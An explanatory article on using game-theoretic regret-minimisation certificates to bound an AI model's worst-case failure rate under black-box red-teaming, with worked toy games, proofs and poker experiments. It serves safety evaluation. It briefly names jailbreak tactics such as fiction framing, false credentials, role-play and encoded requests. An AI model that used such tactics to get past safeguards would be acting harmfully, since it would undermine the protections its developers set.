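# Certifying an AI model's worst-case failure rate from black-box play: what regret-minimisation certificates can and cannot bound

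## The question, and the game theory needed to ask it

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find inputs that make it do what its developer meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for a weapon or leaking private data. Outside evaluators usually have only black-box access, which means they can play against the model and see its outputs but cannot read its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Game theorists have long faced a similar problem in poker and other large games, where they want to know how much the best possible opponent could win against a given strategy when nobody can examine the whole game. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, showed that sampled play can give an answer that holds with high probability, backed by what they call a certificate. An AI developer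 would like the same kind of guarantee about a model's failures under attack.

Suppose testers run 10,000 attacks on a chat model, none succeeds, and they want to know what this implies about attacks they didn't try. If they drew their attacks at random from a fixed collection, they have learnt something about that collection, though less than 10,000 failed attacks might suggest. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 on that collection would produce a clean run 37 per cent of the time. The run by itself puts no limit on the success rate of an attack from outside the collection, which might work every time.

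*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies, and concludes that red-teaming regularly misses failures before deployment.

### Testing as a game

The defender is the model under test, together with any filters its developer has put around it. The attacker is the person or machine that chooses inputs to make the defender fail. An attack is a complete plan for choosing those inputs. In a conversation, the plan may depend on the model's replies. For example, the attacker might recast the request as fiction if the model refuses, or claim to be a nurse if it asks for a reason. The attack space is the set of all attacks that a claim should cover. A playthrough is one complete run, from the first input to a scored outcome.

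Attacks and playthroughs are easy to confuse when counting. Most deployed models choose their words partly at random, so an attack has a success probability, and the same attack can fail on one playthrough and succeed on the next. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. "10,000 attacks" might therefore mean 10,000 separate plans or a hundred long conversations.

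This becomes a game if the attacker receives a payoff of 1 when a playthrough ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and the defender receives the negative of that. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses, and the attacker's expected payoff is the probability of failure. Researchers have used this framing since at least 2023, when *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* set a red team of language models against a blue team and tried to bring both towards equilibrium. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used a zero-sum game in which a second AI model scores each pair of prompt and response.

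A worst-case claim that holds under one scoring rule may not hold under another. If only harmful answers count as failures, a model that refuses every request never fails, even though it is useless. Liu and colleagues therefore mix harmless requests in with the harmful ones and let the attacker win by provoking a refusal of a harmless one.

### Three failure rates

People use "failure rate" for at least three quantities. The average failure rate on a test set is the share of playthroughs that end in failure when the attacks come from a particular test distribution. It depends on the choice of test set as much as on the model, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such attack success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety. The success rate of the best attack found is the failure probability under the strongest attack the testers found. The worst-case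 failure rate is the failure probability under the strongest attack in the whole attack space, whether or not anyone has found it.

These can differ widely. If a test tries 10,000 attacks, and the best works 40 per cent of the time while the others never work, the average failure rate is 0.004 per cent. The test shows only that the worst-case failure rate is between 40 and 100 per cent.

Red-teaming thus produces a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about all testing that works through a model's inputs, and notes that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) than particles in the known universe. A longer search can raise the lower bound, but it cannot give an upper bound unless it tries every input. One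 example is enough to show that some attack works 40 per cent of the time, give or take sampling error. A certificate must instead establish something about every attack, such as that none works more than 5 per cent of the time.

How far the lower bound falls short depends on who searches and how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists factors that change the result, including the red team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. It also warns that a failure to find risks does not imply that they are low.

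Poker offers a rare chance to measure the shortfall, because the exact answer is known for some very simple strategies. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares two automated searches for a winning counter-strategy in a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em. Against an opponent that plays at random, a perfect adversary wins 8.80 big blinds (a unit of stake), summed over both seats. The paper's own method, which learns by playing, found 8.71 of that, while an older method built on poker-specific rules of thumb found only 5.69. Against an opponent that always calls, the older method did better, finding 2.31 of a possible 2.33 compared with 1.61 for the learning method. Without the exact values, which are unknown for any AI model, nobody could have told which search was falling short or by how much.

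The worst-case failure rate also doesn't measure how hard a failure is to find. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one hidden losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Similarly, a model with a single obscure but reliable jailbreak (an input that gets round its safety training) has a worst-case failure rate of 100 per cent, and so does a model that obeys every harmful request. Most people would rather deploy the first model, because a successful attack on it is harder to find. Timbers and colleagues propose measuring this difficulty by the amount of training an attacker needs.

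### A game small enough to solve

A toy case with invented numbers illustrates the remaining definitions. A developer can run one of two filters in front of a model, one tuned to catch role-play attacks and one tuned to catch requests in encoded text. The attacker has one attack of each type. The entries give the probability of failure.

| | Role-play attack | Encoded attack |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play filter | 0.1 | 0.5 |
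| Encoding filter | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent strategy. If the developer always runs the role-play filter, the attacker's best response is the encoded attack, which succeeds 50% of the time. If the developer always runs the encoding filter, the best response is the role-play attack, which succeeds 40% of the time. The developer can do better than with either filter alone by using a mixed strategy, which means choosing between the filters at random with fixed probabilities.

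Let *p* be the probability of running the role-play filter. The role-play attack then succeeds with probability 0.1*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 − 0.3*p*, and the encoded attack with probability 0.5*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.3*p*. The attacker will choose the attack with the higher probability of success, so the developer does best to make the two probabilities equal by setting *p* = 1/3. Each attack then succeeds with probability 0.3. By the same reasoning, the attacker does best to choose each attack half the time, which gives a success rate of 0.3 whichever filter is running.

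At this point neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and the failure rate of 0.3 is the value of the game. In a zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium strategy is the best possible strategy "against a maximally strong adversary" (lecture notes for MIT's *Nonlinear Optimization*, 2024).

Exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy than against optimal play. Always running the role-play filter has a worst-case failure rate of 0.5 and so an exploitability of 0.2. Tossing a fair coin between the filters gives 0.35 and 0.05. (Conventions differ: Timbers and colleagues average the two players' shortfalls, while *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) rescales the measure by the range of payoffs. Here exploitability always means the shortfall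 of one player.)

A developer can have low exploitability and still have a model that fails often. In this game, the equilibrium developer has zero exploitability, but its model fails 30 per cent of the time because no mixture of the two filters can do better. For safety, we care about the worst-case failure rate, which equals the value of the game plus the exploitability. We therefore also need the value to turn a bound on exploitability into a bound on the failure rate.

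The toy game also shows that defences with the same average failure rate can have different worst-case rates. On a test set with equal parts role-play and encoded attacks, the role-play filter has an average failure rate of (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3, and the encoding filter has (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. Every mixture of the two also averages 0.3. Across the filters and their mixtures, however, the worst-case failure rate ranges from 0.3 to 0.5.

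In the table, the developer commits to a filter before seeing the attack, whereas a chat model reads the prompt before answering. *MAGIC* (2026) treats red-teaming as a sequential game in which the attacker moves first. Its equilibrium requires the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including prompts that a sensible attacker would never send. If the developer in the table could recognise each attack on arrival and switch on the matching filter, the role-play attack would succeed with probability 0.1 and the encoded attack with probability 0.2, so the worst-case failure rate would drop from 0.3 to 0.2.

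### Regret, and why it leads to equilibrium

Nobody can solve by hand a game whose columns are all possible conversations. The usual alternative is to let two algorithms play each other many times and learn as they go. The measure of their learning is regret: the total shortfall of a sequence of choices against the best single fixed choice in hindsight. In the notation of Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, a player who chooses *x*ₜ in round *t* and receives *u*ₜ(*x*ₜ) has, after *T* rounds, a regret of

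max over fixed *x* of Σₜ [*u*ₜ(*x*) − *u*ₜ(*x*ₜ)].

A regret minimiser is an algorithm whose average regret, the total divided by *T*, provably shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. One of the simplest, regret matching, adds up how much better each option would have done than the algorithm's actual play, and plays the options in proportion to their positive totals. Good algorithms keep total regret to the order of √*T*, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on average regret roughly tenfold.

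In a four-round example of the filter game, the developer runs the role-play filter twice and then the encoding filter twice, while the attacker alternates between role-play and encoded attacks. The failure probabilities are 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2. If the attacker had used the encoded attack throughout, the total would have been 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. The attacker's regret is therefore 0.2, or 0.05 a round. The developer has no regret, since using either filter throughout against the same four attacks would also have given 1.2.

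The link to equilibrium takes three steps. Here, *F* is the average failure rate over the rounds, *r*ₐ is the attacker's average regret, and *r*_d is the defender's.

1. Averaged over the rounds, any fixed attack does exactly as well as it would against the defender's average strategy, because failure probabilities average in the same proportions as the strategies do. The worst-case failure rate of that average strategy is therefore *W* = *F* + *r*ₐ.
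2. By the same reasoning, the lowest failure rate that any defender could achieve against the attacker's average strategy is *L* = *F* − *r*_d.
3. Subtract, and *F* drops out: *W* − *L* = *r*ₐ + *r*_d.

The value of the game must lie between *L* and *W*, so the defender's average strategy has an exploitability of at most *r*ₐ + *r*_d. In the four rounds above, *F* = 0.3, which makes *W* = 0.35 and *L* = 0.3. The average strategy there was a fair coin between the filters, and *W* matches the worst case found for it earlier. Farina proves the general identity in a few lines, and *Equivalence Analysis between Counterfactual Regret Minimization and Online Mirror Descent* (2021) calls it well known. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) gives the form most papers quote, which is that if each player's average regret is at most ε, the average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, so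 neither player could gain more than 2ε by deviating.

Two details of this proof matter for AI testing. First, the proof is about the average of the strategies played, which may not resemble the last one. Second, calculating the attacker's regret required the whole table, including how the encoded attack would have done in rounds where the attacker did not use it, and a tester with black-box access does not have that table.

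### The argument in four premises

Zhang and Sandholm compensate for the missing table by building a partial copy of the game from sampled playthroughs and setting upper and lower bounds on everything outside it. Their argument applies to an AI model as follows.

1. The game can be written down. Evaluators can state in advance the attack space, the moves open to each side, what each side sees, and the rule that scores a failure.
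2. Untried attacks can be bounded. For every part of the game that the playthroughs did not reach, evaluators have a correct upper limit on the failure rate, and the limit is low enough to be of use.
3. Evaluators draw their tests suitably, so that the sampled playthroughs support a conclusion about the whole attack space.
4. The tested model is the deployed one, with the same weights, filters and settings, and with the same behaviour in use as under test.

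If all four hold, then with high probability the deployed model's worst-case failure rate is no higher than the number that the evaluators computed.

In the original setting, premises 1, 2 and 4 take almost no work to satisfy. A poker simulator lists the legal moves at every point, gives the largest pot anyone could still win, and deals from the same deck on every run. Zhang and Sandholm include the corresponding conditions in their definition of a black box.

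They need very little from premise 3, because their correctness theorem holds for any exploration policy and the players may therefore choose their strategies however they like. But that freedom depends on premise 2. An evaluator who has no limits for the unexplored part must rely on the test distribution instead, and Kaur shows that a run with no failures on one distribution does not bound the failure rate under another without a further assumption linking the two.

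Premise 2 looks the weakest when the defender is a language model. An upper limit of 1 is always correct, since no failure rate exceeds 1. But if the attacker can steer play into a region where nobody can justify a limit below 1, the certified worst-case failure rate is also 1.

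## How a certificate is computed from sampled play

*Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) defines a certificate and shows how to check one. A year later, Zhang and Sandholm showed how to obtain one from play alone. Both papers treat a game as a tree. Each node is a position, the branches below it are the moves available there, and each leaf carries a payoff. At some nodes a player moves, and at others chance does. Players in a card game can't see each other's hands, so several nodes may look the same to the player whose turn it is. Such a group of nodes is called an information set, and a strategy must treat them all alike. Payoffs here are always the attacker's.

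### Cutting off the unexplored parts

A pseudogame is a game tree in which some leaves have a lower bound α and an upper bound β on the payoff instead of an exact payoff. It is a trunk of the real game if it can be made by cutting branches off the real tree, and if the bounds at each cut hold for every outcome beyond that point.

A certificate consists of a trunk, a strategy *x* for the attacker and a strategy *y* for the defender. To check it, one calculates two numbers. The first, β\*(*y*), is the most that any attacker could win against *y* if every cut branch were worth its upper bound. The second, α\*(*x*), is the least that *x* could win against any defender if every cut branch were worth its lower bound. If the difference between them is at most ε, the trunk and the strategies form an ε-certificate.

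This carries over to the full game because every real payoff beyond a cut lies between its lower and upper bounds. The best real attack on *y* therefore wins at most β\*(*y*), and *x* wins at least α\*(*x*) against the best real defence. The value of the game lies between these two numbers, so the players' exploitabilities add up to at most ε, whatever the players do beyond the cuts.

Computing each number takes one pass through the trunk, from the leaves to the root, so the time for the check grows linearly with the size of the trunk and doesn't depend on the size of the full game. Someone who distrusts the tester's calculation can repeat it without playing the game, though they would have to trust the payoff bounds.

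A certificate can be exact even if testers have never tried one of the attacks. Suppose the filter game gains a third attack, a long conversation that nobody has run against either filter, and the evaluators can prove that it succeeds at most 25 per cent of the time. The developer still runs the role-play filter with probability 1/3, and the attacker still splits evenly between the two old attacks. At their upper bounds, the three attacks succeed with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25, so β\*(*y*) = 0.3. The attacker's mixture succeeds with probability 0.3 against either filter, so α\*(*x*) = 0.3, the gap is zero and the certificate is exact. If the provable limit were 0.6 instead, β\*(*y*) would rise to 0.6 and the gap to 0.3, however many times the testers had run the other two attacks.

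A NeurIPS referee of *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (2020) described the idea as a generalisation of alpha-beta search to games with hidden information. Chess programs use alpha-beta search to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

### Growing the trunk

The 2020 paper also gives an algorithm for finding a certificate in a zero-sum game:

1. Start with a pseudogame that contains only the root.
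2. Solve the pseudogame twice, once with every cut branch at its lower bound and once with every cut branch at its upper bound.
3. Form the optimistic pair of strategies, which takes the attacker's strategy from the upper-bound solution and the defender's from the lower-bound solution. Expand every cut that this pair can reach, and return to step 2.
4. If the optimistic pair reaches no cut, stop. Output the pessimistic pair, which takes the attacker's strategy from the lower-bound solution and the defender's from the upper-bound solution.

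The pessimistic pair is the best certificate that a given trunk allows, and its gap is the difference between the two solutions' values. A tester who accepts a gap of ε can stop once the values are within ε of each other. Zhang and Sandholm prove that a trunk supports an exact certificate, with a gap of zero, if and only if some optimistic pair reaches no cut.

The test games included two families of card games, Goofspiel and Leduc. In Goofspiel, two players bid for prizes with numbered cards and may use each card only once. Leduc is a small form of poker with one private card per player and one shared card. The algorithm found exact certificates in every case.

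| Game | Nodes in the game | Share of nodes in the certificate | Share after removing unnecessary nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-rank Goofspiel, second player sees the first player's bid | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 6-rank Goofspiel, hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| 5-rank Goofspiel, hidden bids, prizes in random order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| 13-rank limit Leduc | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

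Hidden information and chance both make certificates larger, but a certificate's share of the game falls as the game grows. With hidden bids and a fixed order of prizes, the share was 27.5 per cent for four ranks, 20.5 per cent for five and 13.3 per cent for six. This version of Leduc is infinite because players may keep raising forever. The node count in the table covers only play with up to 12 consecutive raises, and the algorithm never needed to search beyond that. These results are encouraging, but they all come from games with small, regular rules, and the same paper proves that some games have no small certificate.

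### Play from the start only

The 2020 algorithm requires a tester to be able to name any position in the game and see what happens there. Most simulators don't allow this, because play has to begin at the start and chance partly determines where it goes. The experiments also treated the probabilities at chance nodes as known. The paper's theorem about estimating them from samples applies only to a pseudogame fixed in advance, so in principle a tester would have to draw all the samples again whenever the trunk grew.

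The 2021 paper removes both restrictions. The tester gives the black box a strategy for each side and gets back one playthrough from the start. At every node in the playthrough, the black box lists the available moves and gives bounds on the payoff still to come. The bounds must be correct but may be loose.

The pseudogame now has two sources of uncertainty, the unexplored branches and the unknown chance probabilities. Zhang and Sandholm handle them together by building a series of pseudogames that they call a confidence sequence. Each playthrough adds one pseudogame to the series as follows:

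1. An exploration policy, which can be any rule at all, picks a strategy for each side.
2. The two sides play the game once with those strategies.
3. The tester adds every node on the path to the tree, along with its immediate children. Children that play has not reached become cuts, with the bounds that the black box supplied.
4. At each chance node on the path, the tester updates the observed frequency of each outcome.
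5. At every chance node *h* in the tree, the tester averages the upper bounds of the outcomes, weighted by observed frequency, and adds a safety margin. The lower bound is the same average of the lower bounds minus the margin.

The margin is the range of payoffs possible below *h*, multiplied by a radius

*ρ*(*h*) = √[ (|*A*ₕ| ln 2 + ln(*t*² *C*ₜ *n*)) / (2*t*ₕ) ].

Here |*A*ₕ| is the number of possible outcomes at *h*, *t* is the number of playthroughs so far, *t*ₕ is the number of those that passed through *h*, *C*ₜ is the number of chance nodes in the pseudogame, and *n* is the number of players.

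For example, suppose a two-player card game has been played through 10,000 times, its pseudogame has 100 chance nodes, and one of those nodes deals one of 13 ranks. The two terms in the numerator are 13 ln 2 ≈ 9.0 and ln(2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 23.7. If the deal comes at the start of the game, all 10,000 playthroughs pass through the node and the radius is √(32.7/20,000) ≈ 0.04. If it comes later and only 100 playthroughs have reached it, the radius is 0.40. With 16 visits or fewer, the radius is above 1, so the observed frequencies do not narrow the black box's own bounds.

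### Where the radius comes from

The number of outcomes appears in the formula because the value of each outcome isn't known in advance. The value of being dealt a king, for example, depends on how both sides play afterwards, and they choose their strategies after seeing the samples. The estimate at *h* therefore has to be accurate for every possible assignment of payoffs to outcomes at once. The proof establishes this in four steps.

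1. Fix one assignment of payoffs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one, gives a probability of at most 2 exp(−2*t*ₕ*ρ*(*h*)²) that the error exceeds the margin.
2. The error is largest for an extreme assignment, in which every outcome has either the lowest or the highest possible payoff. There are 2 to the power |*A*ₕ| of these.
3. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. The limit from step 1 is therefore multiplied by 2 to the power |*A*ₕ|. The term |*A*ₕ| ln 2 in the radius cancels exactly this factor, which leaves 2/(*t*²*C*ₜ*n*).
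4. A second union bound, over *C*ₜ chance nodes and *n* players, leaves 2/*t*².

Errors can enter only at chance nodes, so if the margin at every chance node is large enough to cover the error there, the bounds at the root are also correct. This gives the correctness theorem, which holds at any time *t* and for any exploration policy. With probability at least 1 − 2/*t*², the bounds computed from samples contain the bounds the same tree would have with the true chance probabilities, for every player and every combination of strategies. After 100 playthroughs, this probability is at least 99.98 per cent.

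One step in the proof loosely treats *t*ₕ as a fixed number, although an adaptive policy decides how often to visit *h* based on earlier samples. Another union bound, over the possible numbers of visits, corrects this but requires a somewhat larger power of *t* inside the logarithm. The paper already allows such changes to the formula for testers who want a higher probability of correctness.

The theorem also applies to only one time *t*, whereas real testers look at their results as they go and stop when they like what they see. Adding up 2/*t*² over all the times a tester checks limits the probability that any check uses a wrong bound. If the tester makes no claim before playthrough 1,000 and then checks after each one, that probability is at most 2/999, or about 0.2 per cent. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives a bound designed for continuous checking in games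 small enough to write as a payoff table. For each pair of moves, the bound holds at all times simultaneously with a probability that the user chooses.

Prior knowledge about chance can narrow the margins. If two chance nodes have the same probabilities, as when both use the same deck, the tester can merge their samples. If the tester knows the probabilities at a node exactly, that node needs no margin, and *C*ₜ falls by one.

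### How fast the uncertainty shrinks

Correct bounds might still be too wide to be useful. For any pair of strategies, the pseudogame gives an upper and a lower bound on the expected payoff, and the difference between them is the uncertainty about that pair. The cumulative uncertainty *U* is the sum, over all *T* playthroughs, of the uncertainty about the strategies in use at the time. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the second main theorem states that the expected value of *U* is at most

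2*C* √(2*TM*) + *N*,

where *C* and *N* are the numbers of chance nodes and of all nodes in the final pseudogame, and *M* is the largest value of |*A*ₕ| ln 2 + ln(2*T*²*Cn*) at any of its chance nodes.

The term *N* comes from the cuts. A playthrough that reaches a cut adds at most 1 to the total and then expands that node, so this happens at most once per node. The square root comes from the chance nodes, where the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k* by the *k*-th visit, and these terms add up to order √*T*.

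Zhang and Sandholm call this the most surprising result of their paper. It holds for any exploration policy, and the figure a tester gets depends only on the part of the game explored, however large the full game is.

The worst-case figure is loose, however. With ten chance nodes of 13 outcomes each, two players and a million playthroughs, the first term is an average uncertainty of 0.18 per playthrough. With a hundred such nodes it is 1.8, which is uninformative because payoffs differ by at most 1. The tester doesn't have to rely on this figure, because they can compute the actual gap from the pseudogame at any time, and it is usually much smaller.

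### Finding a certificate with an exact solver

The first algorithm in the 2021 paper, Algorithm 6.1, repeats three steps.

1. Solve the current pseudogame exactly at its lower bounds and at its upper bounds.
2. Record the difference between the two values as the current gap. The pessimistic pair of strategies has this gap.
3. Play once with the optimistic pair and update the pseudogame.

The algorithm converges because step 3 chooses the optimistic pair. In the upper-bound game, the optimistic attacker wins at least the value of that game against any defender, and in the lower-bound game, the optimistic defender holds any attacker to at most the value of that game. The gap between the two values is therefore no larger than the uncertainty about the optimistic pair. When the gap is wide, the next playthrough uses strategies with at least that much uncertainty, and the theorem on cumulative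 uncertainty limits how often that can happen. The smallest gap found in *T* playthroughs is at most 2*C*√(2*M*/*T*) + *N*/*T* in expectation. Since *M* grows with the logarithm of *T*, the gap shrinks at the rate √(log *T* / *T*) for a given game.

When a single player chooses among slot machines, the algorithm reduces, up to a constant, to UCB1, a well-known method that always plays the machine with the highest upper bound on its payout. If that machine turns out not to be good, playing it brings its bound down.

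No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The paper proves this by considering a choice between a machine that always pays 1/2 and one that pays 1 with a probability slightly above or slightly below 1/2. If the difference from 1/2 is on the order of √(log *t* / *t*), then *t* samples are too few to tell with the required confidence which machine is better, and a wrong choice lowers the expected payoff by about that difference. The logarithm appears because the probability of error has to keep falling as *t* grows. Ignoring constants, √(ln *t* / *t*) is 0.030 after 10,000 playthroughs and 0.0037 after a million, so a hundredfold increase in testing narrows the gap about eightfold.

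### Replacing the solver with a regret minimiser

Algorithm 6.1 solves two whole games every round, which becomes slow or impossible as the pseudogame grows. Algorithm 7.2 replaces the solver with one regret minimiser for each player, each of which makes only one update per round.

1. Each regret minimiser proposes a strategy.
2. Each regret minimiser receives a score for every alternative it could have chosen against the other side's current strategy. The scores are optimistic. The attacker's come from the upper bounds in the pseudogame, and the defender's from the lower bounds.
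3. The two sides play once with the proposed strategies, and the tester updates the pseudogame.

Because the payoff table is missing, the pseudogame contains an upper limit on the success rate of an untried attack instead of the true rate. A regret calculated from upper limits may overstate the attacker's missed opportunities but can't understate them.

Since the tree grows during play, the regret minimisers must be able to add new decision points without changing what they have already learnt. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for poker, can do this because it runs a small regret minimiser at every information set, and a new information set starts with all its regrets at zero. Monte Carlo CFR (MCCFR) can do this too, and it saves time by updating only a sampled part of the tree in each round.

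The output is one average strategy for each side, taken over the strategies that side has proposed. To certify this output, the tester computes β\* for the defender's average strategy and α\* for the attacker's, including the sampling margins, and takes the difference between them. The tester can do this after any round, and it again takes time linear in the size of the pseudogame.

Algorithm 7.2, unlike the exact-solver method, also applies to games with more than two players or where one side's gain isn't the other's loss. In those games it certifies a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate through a shared random signal.

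### Bounds that rise again

With high probability, the gap of the average strategies is a valid bound in every round, but it may not shrink steadily. The upper bound on a rarely used strategy can rise even after much testing. In the card example above, a node with 100 visits had a radius of 0.40 after 10,000 playthroughs. If no later playthrough visits it and the number of chance nodes stays the same, its radius after a million playthroughs is 0.46, because *t* has grown while *t*ₕ has not.

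This is awkward, but Zhang and Sandholm argue that something like it is unavoidable. If the bound on a neglected strategy never rose, the probability that the bound was wrong would stay constant instead of falling over time. To prove a convergence rate, they therefore analyse a different quantity, which compares strategies using each round's bounds instead of the final ones. This quantity equals average regret plus average uncertainty, (*R* + *U*)/*T*, up to a term of order 1/√*T*. It shrinks at the same rate as the gap of Algorithm 6.1, up to logarithmic factors, and is a correct bound with probability 1 − O(1/√*T*).

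A tester who uses a sampling method such as MCCFR may have only random estimates of the terms in this quantity. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) shows that regret calculated from unbiased estimates differs from true regret by at most an amount proportional to √(*T* log(1/*p*)), with probability 1 − *p*. The earlier analysis of MCCFR had a factor of √(1/*p*) instead of √(log(1/*p*)). For an error probability of one in 10,000, the change reduces that factor from 100 to about 3. Even so, the resulting bound is trivial until the number of playthroughs is on the order of *N*² for a pseudogame of *N* nodes, or about 100 million for 10,000 nodes. The experiments therefore use the simpler gap of the average strategies, which has no proven rate but is almost always smaller.

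The paper also warns against running MCCFR with strategies scored by noisy samples of their payoff bounds, without the sampling margin. The strategies would still approach equilibrium, but the certificate might never reflect this. In the counterexample, MCCFR eventually stops playing the worse of two options for good. That option's number of visits is then fixed while its margin grows with *t*, so its upper bound eventually exceeds that of the better option. The certified gap stays at least as large as the difference between the two upper bounds, although the true gap has gone to zero.

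The optimistic scores in Algorithm 7.2 prevent this, because the regret minimiser returns to an option as its upper bound rises. Similarly, a red-team tester who wants a certificate has to keep returning to attacks that have long looked hopeless, which a tester who only wants the strongest attack has little reason to do.

### The experiments with sampled play

Zhang and Sandholm tested the algorithms on their versions of 4-rank Goofspiel with randomly ordered prizes (54,421 nodes) and 13-rank Leduc (166,366 nodes). They compared four methods: MCCFR alone, Algorithm 7.2 with MCCFR as its regret minimiser, Algorithm 6.1 with an exact solver run once every 100 playthroughs, and the same algorithm without any assumptions about how the chance nodes relate to one another. Algorithm 7.2 and the first version of Algorithm 6.1 assumed that the chance probabilities don't depend on the players' moves,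 which is true in both games and lets the tester pool samples.

Every certificate-finding method reached a nontrivial bound with fewer playthroughs than the game has nodes, and every method's gap shrank at roughly 1/√*t* in the long run. "Nontrivial" is a weak standard, because any certified gap below 20 counts in this Goofspiel, where payoffs run from −10 to 10, and any gap below 26 counts in Leduc. The experiments show that a certificate can be informative before anyone has seen the whole game, but not that a tight certificate takes few playthroughs.

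The paper recommends the exact solver when playthroughs take most of the time or money, and the regret minimiser when computation does. Playthroughs against a large language model are slow and cost money, which favours the exact solver as long as the pseudogame is small enough to solve.

### Methods that converge without a certificate

Many algorithms approach equilibrium from sampled play at a similar rate, but most do not provide a measure, computed from the play itself, of how close they have come.

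*Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) proves a limit on MCCFR's average regret that holds with a chosen probability. The limit is a worst-case formula, so the tester can calculate it before playing, but it is very weak for large games. One test game, seven-card Goofspiel, has about 98 million positions. For the variant of MCCFR that samples only chance and the opponent's moves, the formula at 95 per cent confidence gives a limit smaller than the full range of payoffs only after about three trillion iterations. Even without the factor that accounts for sampling error, it takes about 57 billion. For the variant that follows a single playthrough per iteration, the formula has a further factor of 1/δ, where δ is a lower limit on the probability of sampling any given leaf. A tester who doesn't know the tree has no obvious way to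 guarantee such a lower limit. Algorithm 7.2 avoids this requirement because it needs to spread its sampling only over the pseudogame.

MCCFR gets close to equilibrium much sooner than its formula guarantees. Confirming this, however, requires computing a best response in the full game, which took so much computation in the 2021 experiments that Zhang and Sandholm did it only once every thousand iterations. Researchers still use this kind of check where they can. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) comes with software that calculates exact exploitability in five benchmark games, using a representation about a thousand times more compact than the game trees. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a player that departs from equilibrium to take advantage of weak opponents, but only with strategies whose exploitability stays within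 a preset limit. It too calculates that exploitability from a best response over the full tree. A tester with only black-box access cannot use either approach.

Model-free learners don't build a copy of the game. *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Kozuno, Ménard and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that updates its strategy only along the path each playthrough takes. It needs little more than the list of available actions at each information set it meets. With high probability, its equilibrium gap after *T* games is of the order of (*X*√*A* + *Y*√*B*)/√*T*, ignoring logarithms, where *X* and *Y* are the two players' numbers of information sets, and *A* and *B* are their numbers of actions. The paper lists the same rate for Algorithm 7.2, which has to store and update a model of the game. That model lets the tester compute a gap specific to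 the game and the play so far. The model-free guarantee depends on *X* and *Y*, which an outside tester may not know.

*Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (2022) proves that for some games, any learner's remaining shortfall after *T* playthroughs is at least of the order of √(*XA*/*T*). Halving the error in such a game takes four times as many playthroughs, and a game with a hundred times as many information sets takes a hundred times as many for the same error. Zhang and Sandholm's bounds are consistent with this, because in these games the pseudogame has to grow until it contains most of the tree, and the certificate loses its advantage.

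### Certificates for payoff tables, and later work

Related work starts from a payoff table instead of a tree. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) estimates every entry of the table by simulation and uses Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over all the entries. If payoffs have a range of *c* and the table has *I* entries, counting each player's payoff separately, then after *m* samples of each entry, with probability 1 − δ, every estimate is within *c*√(ln(2*I*/δ)/(2*m*)) of the true value. Any equilibrium of the estimated table is then an approximate equilibrium of the real one.

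With two players and ten strategies each, the table has 200 entries. Estimating the entries to within 0.05 on a payoff range of 1, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 1,800 samples of each of the 100 combinations of strategies. The number of samples per combination grows only logarithmically with the size of the table, but the tester has to try every combination. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, which stops sampling a combination once its estimate is good enough for finding equilibria. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) points out that the guarantee for one form of this pruning covers exact equilibria in which no player randomises, but not approximate ones. In some games, an approximate equilibrium is the best that anyone can hope to find.

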